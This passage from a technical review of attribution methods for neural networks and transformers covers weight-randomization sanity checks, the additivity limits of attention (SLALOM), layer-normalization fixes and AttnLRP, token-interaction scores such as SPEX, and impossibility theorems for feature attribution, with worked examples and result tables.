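A map can also stay the same because it was right both times. On MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for a trained network and an untrained one alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore confounds the test. They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

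- For half of the MNIST images they deleted the bottom half of the digit, and the network had to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another the digit, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and the network reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

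On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the last two tasks, they also highlighted the object that determined the label. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and the original tests had shown that such judgements are unreliable. It does refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. But the failure on ordinary photographs remains, and Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the method, under certain conditions, partly reconstructs the input whatever the weights are. The method is of little use to someone who doesn't know the right map in advance, because its maps depend on training for some tasks and hardly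 at all for others.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared it with a test that blurs the highest-scored parts of an image and measures the drop in the model's output. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on the blurring test than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, but Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomization test.

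Part of the reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

for each patch, where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, the best possible result. A "method" that draws fresh random scores each time would beat every real one. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

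Randomizing only the upper layers also preserves some of what the network has learned. Binder and colleagues write a partly randomized network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a region of the image, such as a stretch of grass, then $f$ can't either, so a faithful map has to give that region a low score both before and after the randomization.

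Strong signals from the lower part also tend to stay strong. Suppose two activations in the last trained layer feed into the same random neuron, one is ten times the other, and the larger one contributes positively. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, the smaller one then contributes more only about 3 per cent of the time.

Skip connections preserve still more, because they carry signals around a randomized layer unchanged. The researchers randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections. The map barely changed, which was correct because the logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. This matters for transformers because every attention and feed-forward block has a skip connection around it.

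Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all. A method that is supposed to explain what a model learned must pass this check, but passing is far from sufficient, because a method that outputs random numbers would also pass.

### BERT with random layers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the layer-by-layer test on a BERT model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film review sentences, repeating the randomization ten times per layer. The median cosine similarity between the original and new IG scores was near zero as soon as the classifier on top was randomized. IG without the multiplier gave the same result. Training on shuffled labels also clearly changed the scores.

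They concluded that attributions depend more on the weights for text than for images. They reasoned that embeddings have no visible structure comparable to the outline of a bird, and that summing the signed scores over an embedding's coordinates cancels most of what the multiplier contributes. However, they relied mainly on a different measure for images, structural similarity, and the signed rank correlation for images fell to about zero too. The symmetry of the random weights also makes a median near zero likely for both text and images. Correlations varied more on text than on images, so individual runs could still resemble the original map or its reverse.

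Text also differs from images in that IG multiplies by token embeddings, which are learned weights, rather than by pixels, which are raw data. A pattern that comes from the embeddings may therefore reflect something the model learned, even if it is unrelated to the task.

### Four encoders and four datasets

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these tests on text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They took four pretrained encoders, which are transformers that turn text into vectors for another network to use, and added a two-layer classification head to each. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. The four datasets contained financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and short biographies from which the model had to infer a profession.

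For each of the 16 combinations they made three models. Two went through the same training but started from different random weights in the head. The third, which they called untrained, was a copy of the first with the head reset to random weights. They then explained 1,000 test texts with saliency, SmoothGrad, IG and KernelSHAP, and compared the top quarter of the tokens:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

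where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of top tokens from two models. In a text of 40 tokens, each set has ten. If the two sets share eight tokens, $J$ is 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Two random sets would share two or three, for a value of about 14 per cent. The averages over the 16 combinations were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset head |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
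| IG | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Scores from two models trained on the same task should overlap more than scores from a trained model and one with a random head. For KernelSHAP they did in 15 of the 16 combinations, by at least 25 percentage points. The exception was RoBERTa on whole film reviews, where the overlap was 50 per cent between the two trained models and 85 per cent between the trained model and the one with the random head. For saliency, the two overlaps were within 10 points of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations, and for IG in 7.

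It would be easy to conclude that saliency ignores what a model has learned, but the "untrained" models had lost only their heads. The encoder, which contains nearly all the weights and everything learned from large amounts of text, was the same in both. Its effect on saliency follows from the chain rule. If $E(x)$ is the encoder's output and $h$ is the head, then $f(x) = h(E(x))$ and the gradient for token $i$ is

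$$g_i = J_i^{\top}\, \nabla h$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to token $i$'s embedding. Resetting the head changes $\nabla h$ but leaves $J_i$ alone. If the encoder responds ten times as strongly to "terrible" as to "the", in the sense that every entry of $J_i$ is ten times as large, then "terrible" has ten times the gradient norm under any head. An overlap of 69 per cent therefore shows that the encoder largely determines which tokens get high saliency. Whether saliency would survive the loss of the encoder's weights is a question the experiment doesn't address, and Zafar and colleagues leave it to future work.

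The two comparisons aren't quite matched either. The trained model and its copy differed only in the head, while two trained models could also differ in the encoder's top two layers, which training adjusted in some encoders.

The sign of the scores probably explains some of the contrast with KernelSHAP. For the gradient methods, including IG, Zafar and colleagues took the norm of each token's vector, which removes the sign. KernelSHAP gives each token one signed number, and they mention no step that removes its sign. A random head may rely on quite different words from the trained head, or words that raise a class's score under the trained head may lower it under the random one. Only a signed ranking would move words whose effect reverses from the top to the bottom. The table is therefore weak evidence that KernelSHAP reflects training better in general.

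### Two trained models are not the same function

Zafar and colleagues presented the comparison between the two trained models as a test of implementation invariance. The models predicted the same class for 88 to 98 per cent of the test texts, and the researchers measured overlap only on those texts. They called such models almost functionally equivalent and treated the lack of overlap as a failure of the methods.

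But two models can choose the same class with different logits, and they can differ on texts outside the test set. Implementation invariance requires equal scores only when the outputs are equal for every input. Gradients and IG satisfy it, so when their scores differ between two models, the models must compute different functions. In the earlier example, models that computed $2a$, $2b$ or $a + b$ made identical predictions on all the data but had different correct attributions. Film reviews contain many such alternatives, since a dozen words may each show that the critic liked the film. Zafar and colleagues name this redundancy as a possible cause.

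The result still gives users reason to be careful with the scores. If a bank retrains its credit model and the top reasons for a refusal change while the decision stays the same, both explanations may be correct for their own model, but the applicant can't learn much from either about which facts matter for credit in general.

### Better than random on an untrained model

Zafar and colleagues also measured what share of the tokens they had to replace with the "unknown" token, starting with the highest-scored, before the predicted class changed. A lower share means that the prediction depended more on the highest-scored tokens. The table gives the averages over 15 combinations. It leaves out RoBERTa on whole film reviews, because replacing tokens almost never changed its prediction when the head was reset.

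| Order of removal | Trained model | Reset head |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63% | 43% |
| Saliency | 48% | 34% |
| IG | 43% | 35% |
| KernelSHAP | 27% | 23% |

All three methods did better than random order even when the head was random. A faithful method should do this, because a random head still computes a definite function of the text, and the method should find the tokens that function depends on. The researchers instead count the result as a second failure, since the methods appear to explain a model that has learned nothing about the task.

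A model that knows nothing about the task can still get a good removal score, so a good score does not show that a model uses sensible evidence, though it is commonly read that way. The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because some models' predictions are easier to change than others. Removing 43 per cent of the tokens at random was enough to change the predictions of models with a reset head, against 63 per cent for the trained models. Zafar and colleagues recommend reporting an untrained model's score alongside the real model's.

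### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Many tokens in a long text carry similar evidence, so small differences can decide which of them reach the top quarter. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both comparisons with sentences instead of tokens, on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. For KernelSHAP, they removed whole sentences at a time. The scores from two trained models agreed more than they had with tokens in 8 of 12 combinations, and the four exceptions were all on Wikipedia. The scores from a trained model and its copy with a reset head agreed less than with tokens in 10 of 12.

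On film reviews with BERT, the two trained models had exactly the same top sentences for 53 per cent of the texts, but never exactly the same top tokens. Chance can't explain the agreement on sentences, because two unrelated rankings of ten sentences would have the same top two only about 2 per cent of the time. The trained model and the copy had no top sentence in common for 49 per cent of the texts, against 8 per cent with tokens. This result is less impressive, because an empty overlap is much more likely with a few large units. Two unrelated rankings of ten sentences would have none of their top two in common 62 per cent of the time.

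The researchers summed the IG token scores within each sentence. This made the scores from the two trained models agree more in most combinations, but also made the trained model's scores harder to tell apart from the copy's. Coarser units can make scores more stable without making them depend more on what the model has learned.

### Ten versions of BERT

Both models in these experiments shared one pretrained encoder. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) instead used ten BERT models whose pretraining had started from different random weights. The researchers trained all ten on the same film review sentences and compared the scores for every pair of models by the overlap of the top quarter and by rank correlation. Saliency and IG scores agreed less across the models than scores from ALTI, the researchers' own method.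 ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to every other token's vector in each attention block and multiplies these contributions through the layers.

They treat the higher agreement as greater robustness. However, ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer, so it gives the same scores whichever class is being explained. In the experiment with the reset head, ALTI's scores would be identical before and after the reset, the worst possible result on that test. Some of its stability across the ten models may also come from ignoring the differences between their classifiers. A method can be more stable across training runs because its scores depend less on training.

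### Tests on vision transformers in 2026

Two more recent studies randomized the weights of transformers that classify images by reading them as sequences of square patches. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) replaced all the weights of a medical image classifier with random values and compared the maps from before and after on four images from each of seven datasets. The classifier was small, with about 250,000 parameters. IG changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. The model's built-in explanation, which gives each patch a share of the evidence, kept a similarity of 0.963, but its new ranking of the patches correlated negatively with the original. Only 11 per cent of its top patches stayed the same, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

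Cosine similarity is high when all the scores are positive and of similar size. The scores $(1.1, 1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1, 1.1)$ rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. The measure can therefore stay high after randomization even when the original ranking is lost. It could also exaggerate IG's lead here, because IG scores can have either sign.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomized ViT-B/16, a much larger image transformer, from the top down. Some of its maps kept part of their original ranking even when all the weights were random. The highest rank correlation, 0.454, came from the version of the paper's own method that reproduces a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper also compared the routes by which the method passes credit back through the network. These diverged as soon as the first layer was randomized, so two maps can stay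 similar even when very different calculations produced them.

None of these studies randomized a large language model that writes text from left to right. Their results don't transfer directly, because such a model has an unembedding matrix in place of a classification head and predicts one of many thousands of tokens. Resetting only that matrix would have the same main limitation as resetting only the classification head, so a full test would also have to randomize the layers below it, down to the embeddings. The test would have to compute scores for the original reply at every stage, because a randomized model would write a different reply and the scores could change just because the target had changed.

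## Can one score per token describe a transformer?

Scores can depend on what a model has learned and still leave out how its tokens work together. Take two small functions whose inputs $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a token is present and 0 when it is absent. OR, $f = \min(1, a + b)$, returns 1 if at least one token is present. AND, $f = ab$, returns 1 only if both are. For the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the results are:

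| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing one token | 1 | 0 |
| IG scores | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both inputs rise together along the IG path. In OR, each derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. In AND, each derivative rises steadily from 0 to 1. The derivatives average one half in both cases. In the Shapley calculation, the first token added is credited with the whole output in OR, and the second is in AND, so averaging over the two orders again gives each token one half.

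The tokens are redundant in OR and jointly needed in AND, but their scores are the same. Expecting the output to fall by 0.5 when one token is removed is wrong for both functions, since it falls by 0 in OR and by 1 in AND. No other pair of scores solves this. To predict the effect of removing one token from AND, each score has to be 1, but the scores then add up to 2, while removing both tokens lowers the output by only 1.

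The gradient does differ between the functions, but it is zero for both tokens in OR because the output is flat at $(1, 1)$. A reader could conclude that neither token matters.

### The additivity theorem

One score per token describes a model fully only if the model is additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a simplified transformer can't be additive except in trivial cases. In their version of an additive model, a token's weight may depend on its position $i$, and the same kind of sum applies to texts of every length:

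$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

Here $F$ is the log odds of one class over another, which is the difference between their logits, and $b$ is a constant. The trivial cases are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats one token, such as "perfect perfect perfect":

1. All the positions start with the same embedding, so attention mixes identical vectors, each equal to some vector $u$.
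2. Attention weights always sum to one. With $k$ copies of the token, each copy gets a weight of $1/k$, and the mixture is $k \cdot \tfrac{1}{k}\,u = u$, whatever $k$ is.
3. Every position therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector for every $k$, and the same argument applies to each later layer. It also holds for left-to-right models, where a position mixes only itself and the positions before it.
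4. The output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model has to change its output by $w_k$ when the $k$-th copy arrives, so the two can't be equal unless that weight is zero.

### What the proof leaves out

The simplified transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in a real model. With these embeddings, the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical, and the model could in principle count them. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward block would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size can store. This reply is weak because a network can turn an average back into a sum just by multiplying it by the number of tokens, which doesn't require storing each text separately.

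A bigger problem for the argument is the special start token that BERT and many language models put before every text. The proof treats it as an ordinary token, but in a real input it occurs once, before the repeated tokens. If attention weights all positions equally, the start token gets $1/(k+1)$ of the weight and the $k$ copies of "perfect" together get $k/(k+1)$, which is $1/2$, $2/3$ and $3/4$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$. The mixture now changes with $k$, so step 2 fails.

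An additive model is even possible in this case. Let attention carry the vector $(w(t), 0)$ from each ordinary token $t$ and $(0, 1)$ from the start token. With equal attention weights and $n$ ordinary tokens, the mixture is

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i w(t_i)}{n+1},\ \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the first number by the second gives $\sum_i w(t_i)$, the additive model. A wide enough feed-forward block can approximate this division for texts of limited length. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to models with a fixed start token, although training might not find such a solution.

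The proof also compares texts of different lengths, whereas IG and SHAP with a mask token keep the length fixed. When $n$ is fixed, equal attention gives $\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i w(t_i)$, and multiplying by the constant $n$ produces an additive model even without a start token. The theorem therefore applies most directly to methods that delete tokens. It also rules out only a model that is additive on all texts, whereas an attribution has to describe the model's behaviour around a single text.

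### Trained transformers on additive data

The experiments are better evidence about real models, because they used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with their usual positional embeddings. Leemann and colleagues made artificial texts from a vocabulary of ten words, with weights from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect". They drew each text's label at random using log odds equal to the sum of its weights, so the correct model was exactly additive. After training, they gave the models longer and longer runs of "perfect", for which the correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each word. The transformers' output hardly changed, regardless of the number of layers, while ordinary fully connected networks came close to the correct increase.

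Runs of a single word are a harsh test, since only one word in twenty of the training texts was "perfect". The researchers also fitted a linear model to the transformers' outputs on new texts drawn from the training distribution, and its mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51. The true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs varied about as much, the linear model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. The transformers therefore did depart from additivity on ordinary texts, but probably only modestly.

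It can be large on particular texts. A BERT model with four layers gave these log odds:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The first two rows show that "perfect" adds nothing in second position. An additive model fitted to the first four rows must therefore give "worst perfect" −2.6, the same as "worst" alone, but BERT's output was 0.0.

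### SLALOM: two scores per token

BERT's outputs look much more like an average than a sum. The surrogate that Leemann and colleagues propose, a simpler model fitted to the transformer's outputs, is a weighted average. They call it SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, and it gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

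In SLALOM, a token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much that value counts in the average when other tokens are present. For "worst perfect", whose two words have values of 2.5 and −2.6 and equal importance, SLALOM predicts −0.05. A word such as "the" can have a positive value but so little importance that almost any other word outweighs it.

In one test, the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each method's scores to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 per cent lower than that of AttnLRP, the next best method. LIME, KernelSHAP, IG and the gradient did no better than AttnLRP. All five methods assign one number to each token and add the numbers up. The test favoured SLALOM because this version of it had been fitted to the model's outputs on texts with up to five tokens deleted,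 which is nearly the same task.

SHAP did as well as SLALOM on a test that used only the ranking of the tokens. The test changed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured the effect on the prediction. The paper describes this as insertion in the text but as deletion in the caption. Lower scores were better, and both methods averaged 0.032, compared with 0.041 for AttnLRP, 0.094 for LIME and 0.502 for IG. The models were small, two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 that classified film reviews. Additive scores may therefore rank tokens usefully but misstate how much each one matters.

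The runs of "perfect" show that scores can be the wrong size. Each copy should have scored 1.5, but on BERT and GPT-2 the SHAP scores were too high for short runs and too low for long ones. This is unavoidable when the output stays constant, because completeness divides the same total among more and more tokens.

SLALOM can imitate OR, because two tokens with a value of 1 average to 1 whether one or both are present. It can't imitate AND, where each token gives 0 alone and the two together give 1, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

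### Layer normalization and gradient times input

Another part of the transformer, layer normalization, causes trouble for gradient times input. It takes the vector at each position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. If every entry of the vector becomes ten times larger, the divisor does too, and the result stays the same. The output therefore doesn't change when a vector $x$ grows or shrinks along its own direction, which means that

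$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = 0$$

The left side is the total of the gradient times input scores, so they sum to zero whatever the output is.

For example, suppose a simplified layer divides the vector $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, and the output is ten times the first entry of the result, which is 6. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two original entries are 1.28 and −0.96, and multiplying them by those entries gives scores of 3.84 and −3.84. The second entry appears to count against the output as strongly as the first counts for it, although it affects the output only by making the divisor larger.

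Real layers add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the scores before the layer then sum to a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the scores after it. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, that fraction is about one millionth. Skip connections carry some of the signal around these layers, so the scores at a transformer's input don't have to sum to zero, but their sum no longer reliably tracks the output. On one model that classified handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

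IG remains complete, but normalization can distort the gradients along its path. If a vector shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the gradient through the normalization becomes a hundred times larger. This probably contributed to the very large gradients that *Jacobian Scopes* found near the zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2.

Attention also keeps the scores from adding up to the output, but for a different reason. A token affects both the vector that attention carries and the weight on that vector, and the output depends on their product. Gradient times input credits each factor with the whole product, as it does for AND, where both inputs score 1 but the output is only 1.

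Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the divisor and the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient. In the example with $(3, 4)$, the divisor stays at 5, the derivatives become 2 and 0, and the scores are 6 and 0, which sum to the output. The change takes a few lines of code and no extra computing time.

The test of the repaired method started from an empty input, restored the highest-scored parts first, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The repaired method beat plain gradient times input on all nine datasets, which included film reviews, tweets and molecules. On single sentences from film reviews, the test score rose from 0.847 to 0.908. Fixing normalization alone gave 0.907 and fixing attention alone gave 0.855, so nearly all of the gain came from normalization.

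Holding the attention weights constant also discards information. Suppose a word in a question matters only because it directs the model's attention to the right sentence of a document. With constant weights, that word gets no credit for doing so.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the path through the attention weights open. Their method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, has a separate rule for passing credit back through each operation in a transformer:

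- When the model multiplies two numbers, each receives half of the credit. This is the Shapley value with a zero baseline, so for AND the method gives 0.5 to each token.
- For the softmax that produces the attention weights, credit is passed back using a linear approximation at the actual input. Part of it goes to a constant term and never reaches the tokens.
- Normalization layers pass credit straight through, which is equivalent to holding the divisor constant.
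- A nonlinear function of a single number passes all its credit to that number.

One backward pass computes all the scores. On LLaMA 2 7B, a language model that writes from left to right, the researchers replaced tokens in order of their scores, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap is better:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
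|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input did little better than chance, as the analysis of normalization would suggest. The comparison excludes KernelSHAP because it required too much computation to run on a model of this size.

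AttnLRP's gain over the older method was largest on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In a question-answering test, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the annotated answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the older method and 68 per cent for IG. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to the additional softmax and multiplications in the expert layers, for which the older method has no special rules. The test assumes that the model relied on the annotated words, which may not always be true.

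Some of the advantage may also come from gaps in the earlier code. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had no rule for the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that even the newer methods overlook positional encoding, so they lose some of the credit that belongs to a token's position.

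AttnLRP makes the scores more accurate, but it still assigns one number to each token and cannot record that two tokens are needed together.

### Scores for pairs and groups of tokens

An interaction score records this directly. For tokens $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other tokens, it compares the effect of adding both with the effects of adding each one separately:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

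With no other tokens, the result is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for AND and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR. A positive score means the tokens' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means their effects overlap. The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over all sets $S$, much as the Shapley value does for single tokens.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither is a positive word. This can happen if a classifier outputs 0 with both words masked, −1 with only one visible and 2 with both visible. Adding a word first lowers the output by 1 and adding it second raises it by 3, so each word's Shapley value is the average, 1. The interaction score is $2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4$, which shows that the positive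 effect comes from the combination. SLALOM can't capture this case either, because an average of −1 and −1 can't be 2.

The drawback is the number of combinations. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Methods that go through every combination become impractical at about 20 tokens.

One way to save computation is to examine only promising pairs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) chooses its candidates by scoring each feature separately, using gradients and attention. This may leave out a token that scores low alone but matters a great deal in combination, as can happen with OR, where both gradients are zero.

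SPEX searches for important groups without listing them all. It rewrites the value function as a sum with one term for every group $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\, F(T)$$

The sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's tokens are present, and $F(T)$ is the size of the group's effect. For both AND and OR, $F$ is $-\tfrac14$ for each single token. For the pair, it is $\tfrac14$ in AND and $-\tfrac14$ in OR. Apart from the constant term, the two functions therefore differ only in the pair's term.

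SPEX assumes that $F(T)$ is close to zero for almost every group. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages from noisy signals, so that it can identify the groups that matter from how the output changes. This let Kang and colleagues explain inputs of about 1,000 words or other units. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs under random masking up to 20 per cent better than methods that score single tokens.

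Random masks hide about half of the text, so this test mostly measures behaviour on badly damaged sentences. This particularly disadvantages KernelSHAP, which gives most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that SHAP's predictions on such tests can be worse than always guessing the average output.

Interactions between tokens can suggest explanations that single scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 per cent of the time. SHAP found that the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suggest that the model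 was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but it is a single example and doesn't show that the model had memorised the original.

They also tested SPEX on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three sentences was exactly the three that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right sentences but not that it correctly identified how the model combined them.

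*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) builds pair scores from AttnLRP and compares them with pairs chosen by people, using eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The baseline scores each pair by adding the two tokens' ordinary scores and taking the absolute value. Two tokens with scores of 3 and −3 therefore total zero and rank last, however strongly they interact. This rule was chosen to expose what single scores miss, but it favors the new method more than adding the absolute values of the two scores would.

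SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 units, which is too many for most uses of a large model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues found in two tasks that when a group of tokens had a large effect, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. More than 80 per cent of the groups formed by dropping one token from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX relies on this pattern. It runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy, though a list of 200 interactions is much harder to read than a heatmap.

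ProxySPEX can fail when the pattern doesn't hold. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two tokens is present and 0 otherwise. Then $F$ is zero for each token and $-\tfrac12$ for the pair. A decision tree is built by choosing one token at a time, and neither token improves its predictions alone, so there is no reason to choose either one first. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees did worse in simulations with interactions of this kind.

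## Does a high score mean that changing the token would change the output?

A score can mislead even when no tokens interact. Suppose a model reads a single token whose embedding is one number $x$. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Compare two such models:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method, including IG and SHAP, has to give the token a score of 1 in both models. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $h$ has a slope of $3 - 4 = -1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $h$ to 0.88. The score misses this difference because it measures only the net rise from the baseline, while $h$ peaks at $x = 0.75$ and is falling at the input.

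### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. It examines whether a user can tell from the scores how the output changes when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its real value. This kind of question comes up when a loan applicant wonders whether a higher income would help, or when a doctor wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

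They treat the user's conclusion like the result of a medical test. Suppose the user is testing whether the output falls as the feature rises. The test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it reports a fall when the output does fall, and its *specificity* is the probability that it reports no fall when the output doesn't fall. A test that always reports a fall has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5 for both. The two numbers add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the model, and to 2 for a perfect test. Because the user doesn't know which model they have, both numbers are for the least favourable model in the class.

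The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around its real value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, if a test uses the scores of a complete and linear method, such as IG or SHAP, its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, so it cannot guarantee a better result than random guessing. "Linear" here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

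The proof builds models to order. Take the baseline 0 and the input 1 again, and let the question concern values between 0.8 and 1.2. One model rises there, with $f(x) = x$, and another falls, with $f(x) = 2 - x$. Between 0 and 0.8, each model follows a straight line whose slope $\beta$ we are free to choose. Completeness then gives these scores:

| | Output at the baseline | Score | Slope $\beta$ for a score of 0 | Slope $\beta$ for a score of 1 |
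|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | $0.8 - 0.8\beta$ | $0.2 + 0.8\beta$ | −0.25 | 1 |
| Falling model | $1.2 - 0.8\beta$ | $-0.2 + 0.8\beta$ | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Either model can produce any score. If a user answers "falling" with probability $p$ given a particular score, they are right with probability $p$ about the falling model and $1 - p$ about the rising one, and these add up to 1. The same construction works for a model that is flat near the input, so neither a zero score nor a high score shows whether changing the feature would change the output.

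The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not make a method's scores a reliable guide to local behaviour. Some later papers misreport it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG and SHAP have both properties.

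### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over very simple models. These have the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. They prove that a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models when the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between one half and 1. The proof also needs baseline values that average zero, a condition missing from the statement. For $n = 2$, the slope at the input is $2a - 1$, and the share of wrong signs depends heavily on the baseline:

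| Baseline | Score | Wrong sign if $a$ is between | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 or 0.8, equally likely | $0.36a - 1$ | 0.5 and 2.78 | 31% |
| 0 | $a - 1$ | 0.5 and 1 | 15% |
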